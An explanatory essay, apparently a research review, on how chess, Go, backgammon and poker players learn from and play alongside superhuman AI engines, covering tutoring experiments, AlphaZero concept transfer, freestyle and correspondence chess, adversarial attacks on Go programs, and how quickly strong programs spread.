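The manual also shows the circularity that affects graded moves in Go. When a version of GNU Backgammon that looks ahead plays a weaker version that doesn't, and the weaker version grades the match, the weaker version comes out as the favourite. Nearly all serious players now study with eXtreme Gammon, so a low PR from that program partly reflects agreement with the program they learned from. This could be misleading. In 1995, TD-Gammon would have given full marks to a player who split with an opening 2-1, but a modern program would count the play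 as a small error.

The published evidence on champions consists largely of individual matches, such as the 2003 world championship final, which Van der Tak, Bower and colleagues annotated with the help of GNU Backgammon. Even if every final were graded, a change in the winners' error rates could reflect a change in who entered. Pack (2013), in *Petko Kostadinov vs. Lars Trabolt*, notes that the world championship usually doesn't attract most of the world's best players, and that the top events in Chicago and Copenhagen arguably have stronger fields. Champions have very probably improved since the 1980s, given that programs have overturned so many of their shared beliefs, but isolated matches can't show by how much.

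The evidence on ordinary players is mostly personal records. In *Mistake, errors and statistics*, lassehjorthmadsen analysed his own online backgammon games and found that he made fewer and smaller errors than his opponents, who included beginners. His average mistake in offering or accepting a doubling of the stakes was more than twice as large as his average mistake in moving checkers. His checker mistakes still added up to much more in total, because he moved checkers far more often.

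## How much skill remains when the AI is taken away?

The most direct evidence of how much skill remains without AI comes from the chess experiment mentioned earlier, in which students trained with two versions of the same AI tutor and then took a test without it. Tournament games can't show how long skill lasts without a program, because most players keep training with one.

### A tutor with and without a help button

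Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) describe the experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150. For 12 weeks they played training games at home against an engine matched to their level, alongside their usual lessons with a coach.

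The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the help students received. At critical points in a game, every student saw a message that there was a best move to find, but not which move it was. After the student moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the move the student had missed and why it mattered. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation. Both groups trained with AI, so the comparison measures the effect of the button.

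The students without the button improved their unaided performance by 64%, and those with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap persisted in tests weeks after the training ended. If both groups started at 100, they finished at 164 and 130, so the students with the button gained less than half as much but ended about 21% behind.

The training games gave the opposite impression. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, one of the researchers says that the students with the button performed better during training, although the others eventually caught up. Judging the two tutors by assisted performance in the first weeks would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

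Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. That drop is less than half of the difference between the groups, so these students probably also learned less from each game.

Asking for help did harm when the position was difficult for the student but within reach, and made little difference when it was very easy or very hard. This fits the researchers' explanation that the button replaced useful thinking, but this part of the evidence is not randomised, because the students chose when to press it. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 1,873 Lichess players. Those who thought longer before moving improved more, though this may be because ambitious players do both.

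Being good at chess did not protect students from learning less when they had the button. The loss was much smaller for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar students without the button.

Even the students with the button seem to have benefited from the training. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club players without access to the platform. This comparison is weaker because the participants had agreed to take part and may have been keener to improve. Outside games, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used AI did worse on their own afterwards and gave up more easily.

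### Why the students kept pressing the button

By the end of the 12 weeks, the students' requests had risen to one every three or four moves, even though they knew the downside. One student told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

Pressing the button helps immediately, but the harm from each press comes later and is too small to notice. A student who has decided to use it less has to make that choice again at every move. The platform also ranked students on a leaderboard based partly on performance, which may have made the immediate benefit more attractive.

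Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model AI as a temptation of this kind for junior researchers. In a much simplified version, let $b$ be the immediate benefit of pressing the button, $c$ the later cost, and $s$ the effort of resisting. Compared with having no button, pressing it is worth $b - c$ and resisting is worth $-s$. The student presses it when

$$b - c > -s, \quad \text{or} \quad c < b + s$$

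Suppose $b$ is 2, $c$ is 3 and $s$ is 2. Pressing the button leaves the student 1 worse off and resisting leaves her 2 worse off, so she presses. If $c$ is 5 instead, she resists, but the effort still leaves her 2 worse off than she would be without the button. In the economists' full model, AI can also make people worse off even if they never use it, although in some cases it leads them to learn more.

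This may explain an odd result in the students' survey. When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the students with the button, the largest share, picked training with no tips. That choice would also have removed the automatic messages, which were probably good for them.

The model doesn't explain why requests kept rising. Many students said the button reduced their sense of accomplishment, and once a win no longer felt like their own, they may have had less reason to hold back from using it in the next game.

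### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The chess students were learning things a good coach could have taught them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best players something no coach knew.

They first had to find it. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores possible continuations, and its neural network turns each position into a long list of internal numbers, 16,384 of them at one stage. Schut and colleagues compared a continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one that it rated lower. They looked for a direction $v$ in these numbers along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high at every step:

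$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the internal numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior continuation, and $v$ should use as few of them as possible. Each such direction is a candidate concept, which might be familiar, such as active pieces, or have no name. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, only 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

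The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, trained that version on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

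The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers showed them AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without naming or describing the concepts. The players then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

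| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, no matter how the gains were spread over the concepts. Even with an error of 0.32, the improvement could be more than two and a half standard errors, so luck alone is not a very likely explanation.

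The cause of the improvement is much harder to determine because there was no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but each round had only four per concept, so the second set may have been easier. The players also learned from the answers that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves.

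No control group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the second set. The researchers made that comparison only with their AI student, which learned faster from examples of the concept than from random positions. They also did not test the grandmasters again weeks later.

The scores could also understate what the players learned. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second set but then chose another. The study makes it plausible that world-class players can pick up a new idea from a few examples. It can't show how large the effect is, whether it lasts, or whether ordinary players could do the same.

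### A recipe for beating superhuman Go programs

A person can also learn something very effective from an AI without getting better at the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human, yet it lost to amateurs.

The program wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to such groups and typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

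Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the study's authors, learned the method from the program's game records. He played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help and won more than 90% of the games. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent.

Pelrine had learned an idea, not only a sequence of moves. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo and won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero as well, and other people have since used the method against several more programs. But these wins are almost no evidence of how well he would do against a human professional, even one these programs could beat, because a professional would see the danger to the ring.

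A recipe like this is only useful while the weakness exists. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacking program then stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this repair and two others held up against newly trained attackers:

- One new attacker still won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. It used a larger ring of a different shape.
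- The researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker beat it in 81% of games, after training with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. KataGo was searching less deeply in these games, but still played at a superhuman level.
- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

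The repairs therefore stopped the known attack but not its variants. Online players discovered new versions of the ring by themselves, and a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation. Someone who had memorised only the original sequence would probably have lost the advantage after the first repair, while someone who understood the idea could look for a new version.

### What people can keep

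Recipes are the easiest thing to learn from a program. Examples include the ring attack, the corner patterns that Go professionals adopted, and the backgammon openings that players copied from TD-Gammon. A person can learn them quickly and use them without the program, but the recipes may fail when the situation changes.

Corrected rules of thumb are useful in more situations. Go players used to learn as children that a "shoulder hit", a move diagonally above an opponent's stone, belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth line against Lee Sedol. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that people now consider this a reasonable move. Players only had to stop ruling it out to benefit.

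People don't always adopt a better rule in full. Dharna and colleagues also quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war. He learned from Meta's program Diplodocus to seize certain safe regions when under attack, even at the cost of his home territory. But he won't copy the program's risky opening as Germany. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of ruining a game he might otherwise have done well in.

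Players can probably also learn to judge typical positions differently. AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to having more pieces, and more to space and active pieces. One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two on a concept that combined improving the position of one's own pieces with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. However, another who studied a concept about space later rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could reply by trying to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero had calculated that the rook making this reply would be badly placed, and without that calculation it was hard to overrule the old habit of counting pieces.

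Deep calculation itself does not transfer. As Schut and colleagues put it in the preprint, "computational capacity cannot be transferred", though people may still learn ideas that a program found by calculating. This limits which recommendations are worth copying. Suppose an engine's best move wins only if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, and otherwise loses. Someone who finds each of them 80% of the time will win with probability

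$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A simpler move that gives this player a 50% chance is better, even if the engine rates it lower. An engine that almost never misses the follow-up should choose the difficult move.

This may be why the measured gains of Go professionals are concentrated in the opening. Players can prepare typical openings at home and use their conclusions in a game, but they have to work out most middle-game fights on the spot.

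### Do explanations make engines better teachers?

Language models could explain the reasons for moves, which engines leave players to work out for themselves, and the newest ones can also play well. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a small language model that plays like a typical grandmaster and explains its moves. The model analyses the positions that its best candidate moves lead to and combines the results into a better explanation of the current position. The researchers then train the model on these explanations. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697.

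That measures how well the model plays, not what its readers learn. An explanation helps someone play alone only if it applies to other positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests something close to this. It asks models what becomes true after a good move but not after an alternative, then checks whether the ideas in their answers also separate good from bad positions in continuations the models haven't seen. The explanations from eight language models, including four of the most advanced, often relied on superficial features of the position.

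An explanation can also sound convincing while having little to do with why the move was chosen. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used 200 endgame puzzles to test whether one model could work out another's chosen move from its explanation. It usually could, but mostly because the explanation revealed the move. Once all such hints were removed, the explanation added little to the board position. Plausible explanations taken from other puzzles made models less likely to choose the correct move. Human students might be misled in the same way, though the experiment did not test them.

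A proper test would give people explanations and later have them play without any. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) has roughly this design. Learners practised simple chess tactics with recommended moves and got no explanation, an empty one or a useful one, then took a test. But the researchers wrote the explanations, so the study can't show whether a language model's explanations would help. There is still no good evidence that language models' explanations of engine moves improve people's unaided play.

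The experiment with the help button suggests that the timing of an explanation may matter as much as its quality. Both groups of students received explanations of the best moves. One group saw an explanation only after trying to find the move. The students with the button could read the answer and the reason first, and they learned less.

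## How well does a weak player do with a strong engine at hand?

A player rated 1500 has almost no chance alone against an opponent rated 2800, roughly the level of the best humans. The difference is 1300 points, so the Elo formula gives an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{1300/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1778} \approx 0.0006$$

That is about one draw in 900 games. The true figure may be higher, because favourites tend to score less than the formula predicts, but the weaker player would still lose nearly every game.

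Now suppose the weaker player, rated 1500, copies every move from a modern engine. The opponent is in effect playing the engine, so the weaker player becomes the clear favourite. If the opponent copies the same engine, the engine is playing itself, and the 1300-point difference between the two people no longer matters. This is full delegation, the extreme case in which the AI does all the work.

Delegating to an engine is also cheap. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters. Today, Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out, Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary laptop.

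We can't use the Elo formula to predict exactly how well a player who copies an engine's moves would do, because engines get their ratings by playing other engines and rarely play people. The formula predicts that a human rated 2800 would score 5 points in 100 games against an engine rated 3300 on an engine-only list, but that estimate is unreliable.

### Two amateurs who beat grandmasters

Freestyle chess was a good test of whether a person can do better than just copying the engine's moves, because teams could use any help they liked, from people or machines, within the time limit.

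The most famous result came in June 2005. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and about 1390, won a tournament in which the other three semi-finalists were grandmasters also using computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½–1½ in the final. Two Hydra machines, built specially for chess and running on 16 and 32 processors, had already gone out, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

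Kasparov wrote that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes the passage, and people have repeated his conclusion ever since.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mostly two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually chose up to three candidates, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They split the candidates between them, analysed them separately and then compared the different engines' evaluations of the best lines.

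Their account also shows that they knew a great deal. Stephen had tested the decisive game's opening in hundreds of games between engines. At move 16 the team was still following this preparation and had two more minutes on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov was using up time. At move 23 they rejected the move nearly every engine preferred, because another move disrupted Dobrov's plan. The other three games of the final were draws, so one well-prepared opening may have decided the title.

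"Weak human" is a misleading description of Cramton and Stephen. They were weak at playing chess alone, which is what a rating measures, but they were experts on openings and on the habits of particular engines. Their win is good evidence that skill at unaided chess mattered little once everyone had an engine, which fits what Krakowski and colleagues found. It is weaker evidence that Cramton and Stephen's method of choosing moves, rather than their preparation, made the difference.

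It was also a single tournament with short matches, and they said they probably had a lost position in one game. ChessBase reports that Cramton reached another final, at the eighth event in the series, so he was probably not just lucky. Anson Williams of England was probably not just lucky either. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that his team won a 30-player freestyle event with 20½ points from 29 games. Williams had been winning such tournaments since 2007.

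### Could the teams beat a computer playing alone?

By 2007 it was doubtful that a human with an engine had an advantage over an engine alone. In the sixth event of the series, which had 112 participants, an unaided 32-processor computer finished first in the stage before the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the winners were Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an International Master (the title below grandmaster). The best teams could still finish ahead of a powerful computer, but these winners were not amateurs.

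Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* is a broader test. It compares 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, all graded with a later engine, Stockfish 4. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

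Both results can be true if the teams usually found the best move but made bigger mistakes when they missed it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because many of the computer games had longer time limits. Even so, it suggests that an average freestyle team was at best slightly better than a good engine playing alone. Engines have become much stronger since then.

### Correspondence chess

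In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) generally lets them use engines. The table shows how often games in the ICCF's world championship finals ended in a draw. The figures up to the 32nd final come from records published by the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and those for the 33rd come from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

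| Final | Years | Games drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The last two figures make recent finals look more decisive than they were. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Excluding his games, 97% were draws. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of former champion Aleksandr Dronov, and the ten players who gained those points shared the title. Tani (2026) notes with regret in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn.

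Other databases and tools improved over the same years, so engines need not explain the whole rise, but they are the most likely reason it went so far. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65–75% among elite human players and about 95% between top engines. Correspondence players now draw about as often as engines do. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, explains that even the strongest players can hardly gain an advantage when both sides play nearly perfect moves. Lower-rated correspondence players draw far less often, so access to engines has not made everyone equal. Some may use weaker hardware, spend less time or prefer their own moves.

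So many draws also make human skill hard to see. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that draws account for about 98% of games in many tournaments. Even if the better player won all the remaining games, that player would score only

$$0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.51$$

which corresponds to an advantage of about 7 rating points. A person might still be improving on the engine's moves, but if the opponent can hold a draw anyway, the results will not show it. The ICCF adopted a new rating system in 2023 because the old one could barely distinguish its top players. Correspondence players have also started testing a scoring system that gives different points for different kinds of draw.

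### What correspondence champions say they add

Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th world championship with a rating of only about 2200 in ordinary chess, which is strong for a club player but far below grandmaster level. In an interview in *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016), he says that people contribute mainly by choosing suitable openings and steering the engine towards or away from certain types of position. He advises players to stick with one or two engines and learn their weaknesses. Otherwise a 2200-rated player has to choose between suggestions from several much stronger engines without understanding how the engines differ.

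An endgame from his championship shows how Ljubicic and the engine divided the work. The engine recommended a rook move, but Ljubicic noticed that its assessment did not improve as it searched deeper, and he moved his king instead. Later he spent sleepless nights looking for a clear win, and this time the engine's calculation helped.

Jon Edwards, the 32nd champion, makes a stronger claim for what people contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he describes preparing a surprising bishop move for a 2017 game against the Russian champion. Engines rejected the move because it seemed to lose a piece. They found that it was winning only when Edwards made them examine the position four moves later. His knowledge was useful because he could use it to choose which position the engines should examine.

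But that was before engines with neural networks became standard. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards writes that everything has since changed, and that the main remaining hope of winning may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. His example is a game from the world final in which he followed such a plan for dozens of moves. Completing it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw, so he tried something else and drew after 119 moves.

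The detailed examples from before about 2020 are convincing, even though champions have an obvious reason to emphasise their own contribution. There is much less evidence of a large human contribution today. Edwards won only two of his 16 games in the final, and he says one win came from a clerical error. He has two servers that examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and he blames Russian players' poor results on sanctions that kept them from getting such hardware. If he is right, a player's hardware may now matter more than their understanding of chess.

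Results from the years in between are ambiguous. Dronov won three of the eight finals from the 22nd to the 29th, which suggests skill, but if the same 17 equally good players had entered every final, there would have been about a 15% chance that one of them won at least three. Dronov may also have had better hardware or more time.

### A few hints per game

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) simulated games in which a player gets only one or two moves from the engine and has to find the rest alone. Both players were copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. A full-strength Stockfish monitored the game and occasionally chose a move for White. Each average below comes from a million games. The last column converts the scores into rating points with the Elo formula.

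| Moves chosen by the strong engine | White's average score | Approximate gain in rating points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.515 | 0 |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 | 50 |
| One, when the expected gain is large | 0.656 | 100 |
| One, also considering later chances to help | 0.705 | 140 |
| Two, also considering later chances to help | 0.822 | 255 |

One well-timed move was worth nearly three times as much as five randomly timed ones. A few positions decide the game, but in most, a better move changes little or the weak player soon gives the advantage back.

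This suggests that choosing when to ask for help takes skill, but the simulation doesn't test that directly. The strong engine chose the moments, and it could compare its own move with the weak player's likely moves. A person has to recognise a critical position without knowing the answer, and the worst mistakes often look fine to the player making them. A person's timing would therefore probably be better than random but worse than the engine's. Because critical positions are hard to recognise, a player could also benefit during a game from being told only that there is something to find, as the chess students were.

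People would probably gain less than the weakened engines did, because they are worse at winning from a good position. The engines scored 0.81 after reaching positions at move 30 that Keren estimated were worth 0.75 points on average, but Lichess players of similar rating scored only 0.64 after reaching such positions. Over a range of good positions, the difference averaged about 0.08. Keren subtracts this from the engines' score with one well-timed move and gets 0.63 for people, a gain of about 80 rating points. This adjustment is rough, and Keren has not tested it in games between people yet.

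These gains are large against an equal opponent but small against a much stronger one. If two well-timed moves raised a 1500-rated player's effective strength by 255 points, the expected score against a 2800-rated opponent would be about 0.002, or one draw in 200 games. The real score could differ because the simulation covered only equal opponents. But a few hints clearly can't replace full delegation when the player needs to reach a very high level.

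### How many people want live help?

Outside freestyle and correspondence chess, using an engine during a game is cheating. Keren reports that Chess.com, the largest chess site, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, including those of a few grandmasters. The site has about 200 million members, so it closes about one account in 2,000 each month.

That figure shows that a great many people want the result badly enough to take forbidden help, and that strong players are tempted too. It doesn't measure the share of players who cheat, because many members are inactive, one person can open several accounts, and the site closes only the accounts it catches. Online poker sites, where the immediate reward is money, also ban players from consulting a solver during a hand. The chess students who relied more and more on their help button also wanted the result, though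 they were not cheating.

### When the strongest engine is not the best partner

An engine's best move can be a poor choice for a player who may miss the difficult follow-up it requires. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people and recommends adapting them for less skilled players.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines for this purpose and tested them in two kinds of team chess. In the first, a coin toss before each move decided whether the team's strong or weak member played it, and the two could not consult each other. In the second, the strong member chose which type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the weak member chose the move.

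The weak member of each team was Maia, an engine trained on human games to imitate ordinary players. This version imitates people rated 1100 on Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the players there. On the opposing team, another copy of Maia played with Leela, a very strong engine modelled on AlphaZero.

Hamade and colleagues tried three designs for the strong partner:

- The first looked ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it expected the moves a weak player would make.
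- The second used a strong engine to evaluate positions but averaged over what its weaker partner might do next.
- The third was a version of Leela that had received further training in team games with Maia.

All three designs beat the teams with Leela. The second did best in the coin-toss game, scoring about 66%, and the first did best in the other game, scoring 60%. Yet in ordinary chess against Leela, the first scored only 0.5% and the second 14%. A plain copy of Maia in the strong partner's place did not beat Leela's team, so being weak was not enough to make a good partner.

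The second design's advantage came from its weak partner's moves. In coin-toss games, the design itself lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its partner lost only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The engine gave up 0.21 points per move on its own moves and gained 0.84 on its partner's. Part of that 0.84 came from setting traps for the other team's weak player rather than from helping the partner.

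Strong players make similar allowances. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who says that when he chooses which piece a weaker teammate will move, he often picks an inferior move that suits the teammate better.

The experiment may overstate how much an engine like the second design could help a human player. It used engines imitating people, and the second design had an exact model of its partner, which no engine has of a real person. The experiment is still strong evidence that the best engine for someone who copies every move can be the wrong one for someone who must play some moves alone.

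## How fast did superhuman play spread, and what does that suggest for forecasts?

Weak players can let a superhuman engine play for them only if they have access to one. Chess players had no such access in 1997, because Deep Blue was a single machine that IBM retired after its match with Kasparov. They waited most of a decade for a program of that strength. The comparable wait in Go was about a year. Poker players could buy a useful solver before any program had beaten professionals at no-limit hold'em.

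| Stage | Chess | Go | Two-player no-limit poker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program beats top professionals | May 1997 (Deep Blue) | March 2016 (AlphaGo) | January 2017 (Libratus) |
| People can buy or download a very strong program | 2006 (Deep Fritz) | 2017 (Leela, Leela Zero) | 2015 (PioSOLVER, one situation at a time) |
| A free one runs on common hardware | 2008 (Stockfish) | 2017 (the same programs) | Early 2020s |
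| Players train with programs routinely | 1980s and 1990s, with weaker ones | From 2017 | Late 2010s |
| Researchers measure a change in human play | From 1977 among club players, about 1999 among top juniors | 2017 | No good measurement |

### From one machine to every laptop

The chess dates depend on what counts as superhuman. Commercial programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Garry Kasparov in 2003. Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat Kramnik 4–2 in late 2006, when he was world champion. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, commercial programs therefore took about five and a half years to draw with the best players and nine and a half to clearly beat them.

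Faster computers explain only part of this, because the software also improved. In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 200 million that Deep Blue had examined.

In Go, Leela came out 11 months after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and Leela Zero 19 months after it. A longer wait might have been expected, since Choi and colleagues put AlphaGo's computing power at more than 7,500 times Deep Blue's. But DeepMind had published its methods, other programmers rebuilt them, and volunteers lent Leela Zero their graphics cards for training. Training a neural network takes most of the computing power, and anyone can then copy the finished network and run it with much less.

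Chess then repeated this process. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. Leela, a free chess engine modelled on it, beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship in May 2019, and Stockfish 12 brought neural-network evaluation to ordinary laptops in September 2020. A free equivalent therefore took 17 months to arrive, and one that needed no graphics card took 33. This suggests that the first chess interval probably differed from the Go interval more because of the period than because of the game. A forecaster who treats the nine years after Deep Blue as a typical delay is assuming the conditions of a time when less research was published and there was no easy way to share a trained network.

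In poker, home players could study with PioSOLVER before Libratus beat professionals. PioSOLVER came first because it only solved single situations, which was all that someone studying at home needed, while Libratus could play a whole match. A forecaster who waited for a program to beat professionals would have dated useful access about two years too late.

The same is true of chess, by a much wider margin. Gaessler and Piezunka found that club players gained from chess computers on sale twenty years before Deep Blue's victory. Choi and colleagues describe those computers as training partners and the later Go programs as instructors. Since a partner only has to be better than its user, weaker users can benefit from AI long before it overtakes the experts.

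Go professionals took longer to learn from superhuman programs than to get access to them. At the quarterly rate of improvement Choi and colleagues measured, they would take roughly eleven quarters, or almost three years, to reach their peak gain in the opening. These players had a free program at home and a strong financial reason to study it, yet those in Japan were slower to take it up.

### Where the new grandmasters came from

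FIDE awarded the first 27 grandmaster titles in 1950, 11 of them to Soviet players. In 1972 there were 88 grandmasters, 33 of them Soviet. By the mid-2020s FIDE had awarded around 2,000 titles, and many of the new holders came from countries that had produced almost none before. India had its first grandmaster in 1988 and only two more by the end of 1999, but by mid-2024 it had 85. That year Indian teams won both sections of the Chess Olympiad, and Dommaraju Gukesh became world champion at 18.

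The total number of grandmasters is poor evidence that engines have improved human play, even though engines offer a village in Tamil Nadu the same analysis as a club in Moscow. Players keep the title for life, so the total mostly goes up. They also need a rating of 2500 to earn it, and because ratings are relative, an improvement shared by everyone would not bring anybody new to that level. Growth in the total reflects a larger pool of players and changes in the rating scale at least as much as better chess.

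Comparisons between countries are more informative, because Indian and Russian players belong to the same pool. But a country with twenty times as many tournament players should produce about twenty times as many grandmasters even if the players are no better on average. Chess grew enormously in India after Viswanathan Anand, the country's first grandmaster, became one of the world's best players.

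The only well-measured effect of computers on one region, the 11-point gain in the West, is also too small to explain India's rise. Suppose a country's ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1969 and a standard deviation of 266, the figures for the pre-Covid games of Ben-Moshe and Genesove. The title then lies almost exactly two standard deviations above the mean:

$$\frac{2500 - 1969}{266} \approx 2.00 \qquad\qquad \frac{2500 - 1980}{266} \approx 1.95$$

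If the whole country gained 11 points, the share of players above 2500 would rise from about 2.3% to 2.5%. That is an increase of about a tenth, while the number of Indian grandmasters rose 28-fold. Modern engines may well have a larger effect than the chess computers of the 1980s, but it would have to be much larger to account for the growth in grandmasters.

Superhuman engines alone also don't explain the records for youngest grandmaster well. The record age fell by almost three years between 1991 and 2002. It fell by only about two months over the next 19 years, when superhuman engines became free, and Abhimanyu Mishra set the 2021 record at 12 years and almost 5 months. There may be a limit to how young a grandmaster can be, and a record describes only one child. Still, the big drop came when the best engines on sale were at most about as good as the top players.

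Many other things changed in those eleven years. Players got large game databases, which ChessBase had begun selling in 1987. From 1994 *The Week in Chess* published new tournament games online every week, and chess servers let a talented child play strong opponents from home. Before that, someone far from the main chess centres might have seen a rival's games months later or not at all. Databases and online play may have done more than engines to reduce the disadvantage of living far from those centres, but no study has separated their effects.

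The Indian case suggests that engines were not enough by themselves. Tamil Nadu has about 6% of India's population but more than a third of its grandmasters, although the same engines are available throughout the country. The state has a long history of strong clubs, school chess and sponsors, and Anand comes from there. Gukesh's early coach, Vishnu Prasanna, also kept him away from engines until he was about as strong as a grandmaster.

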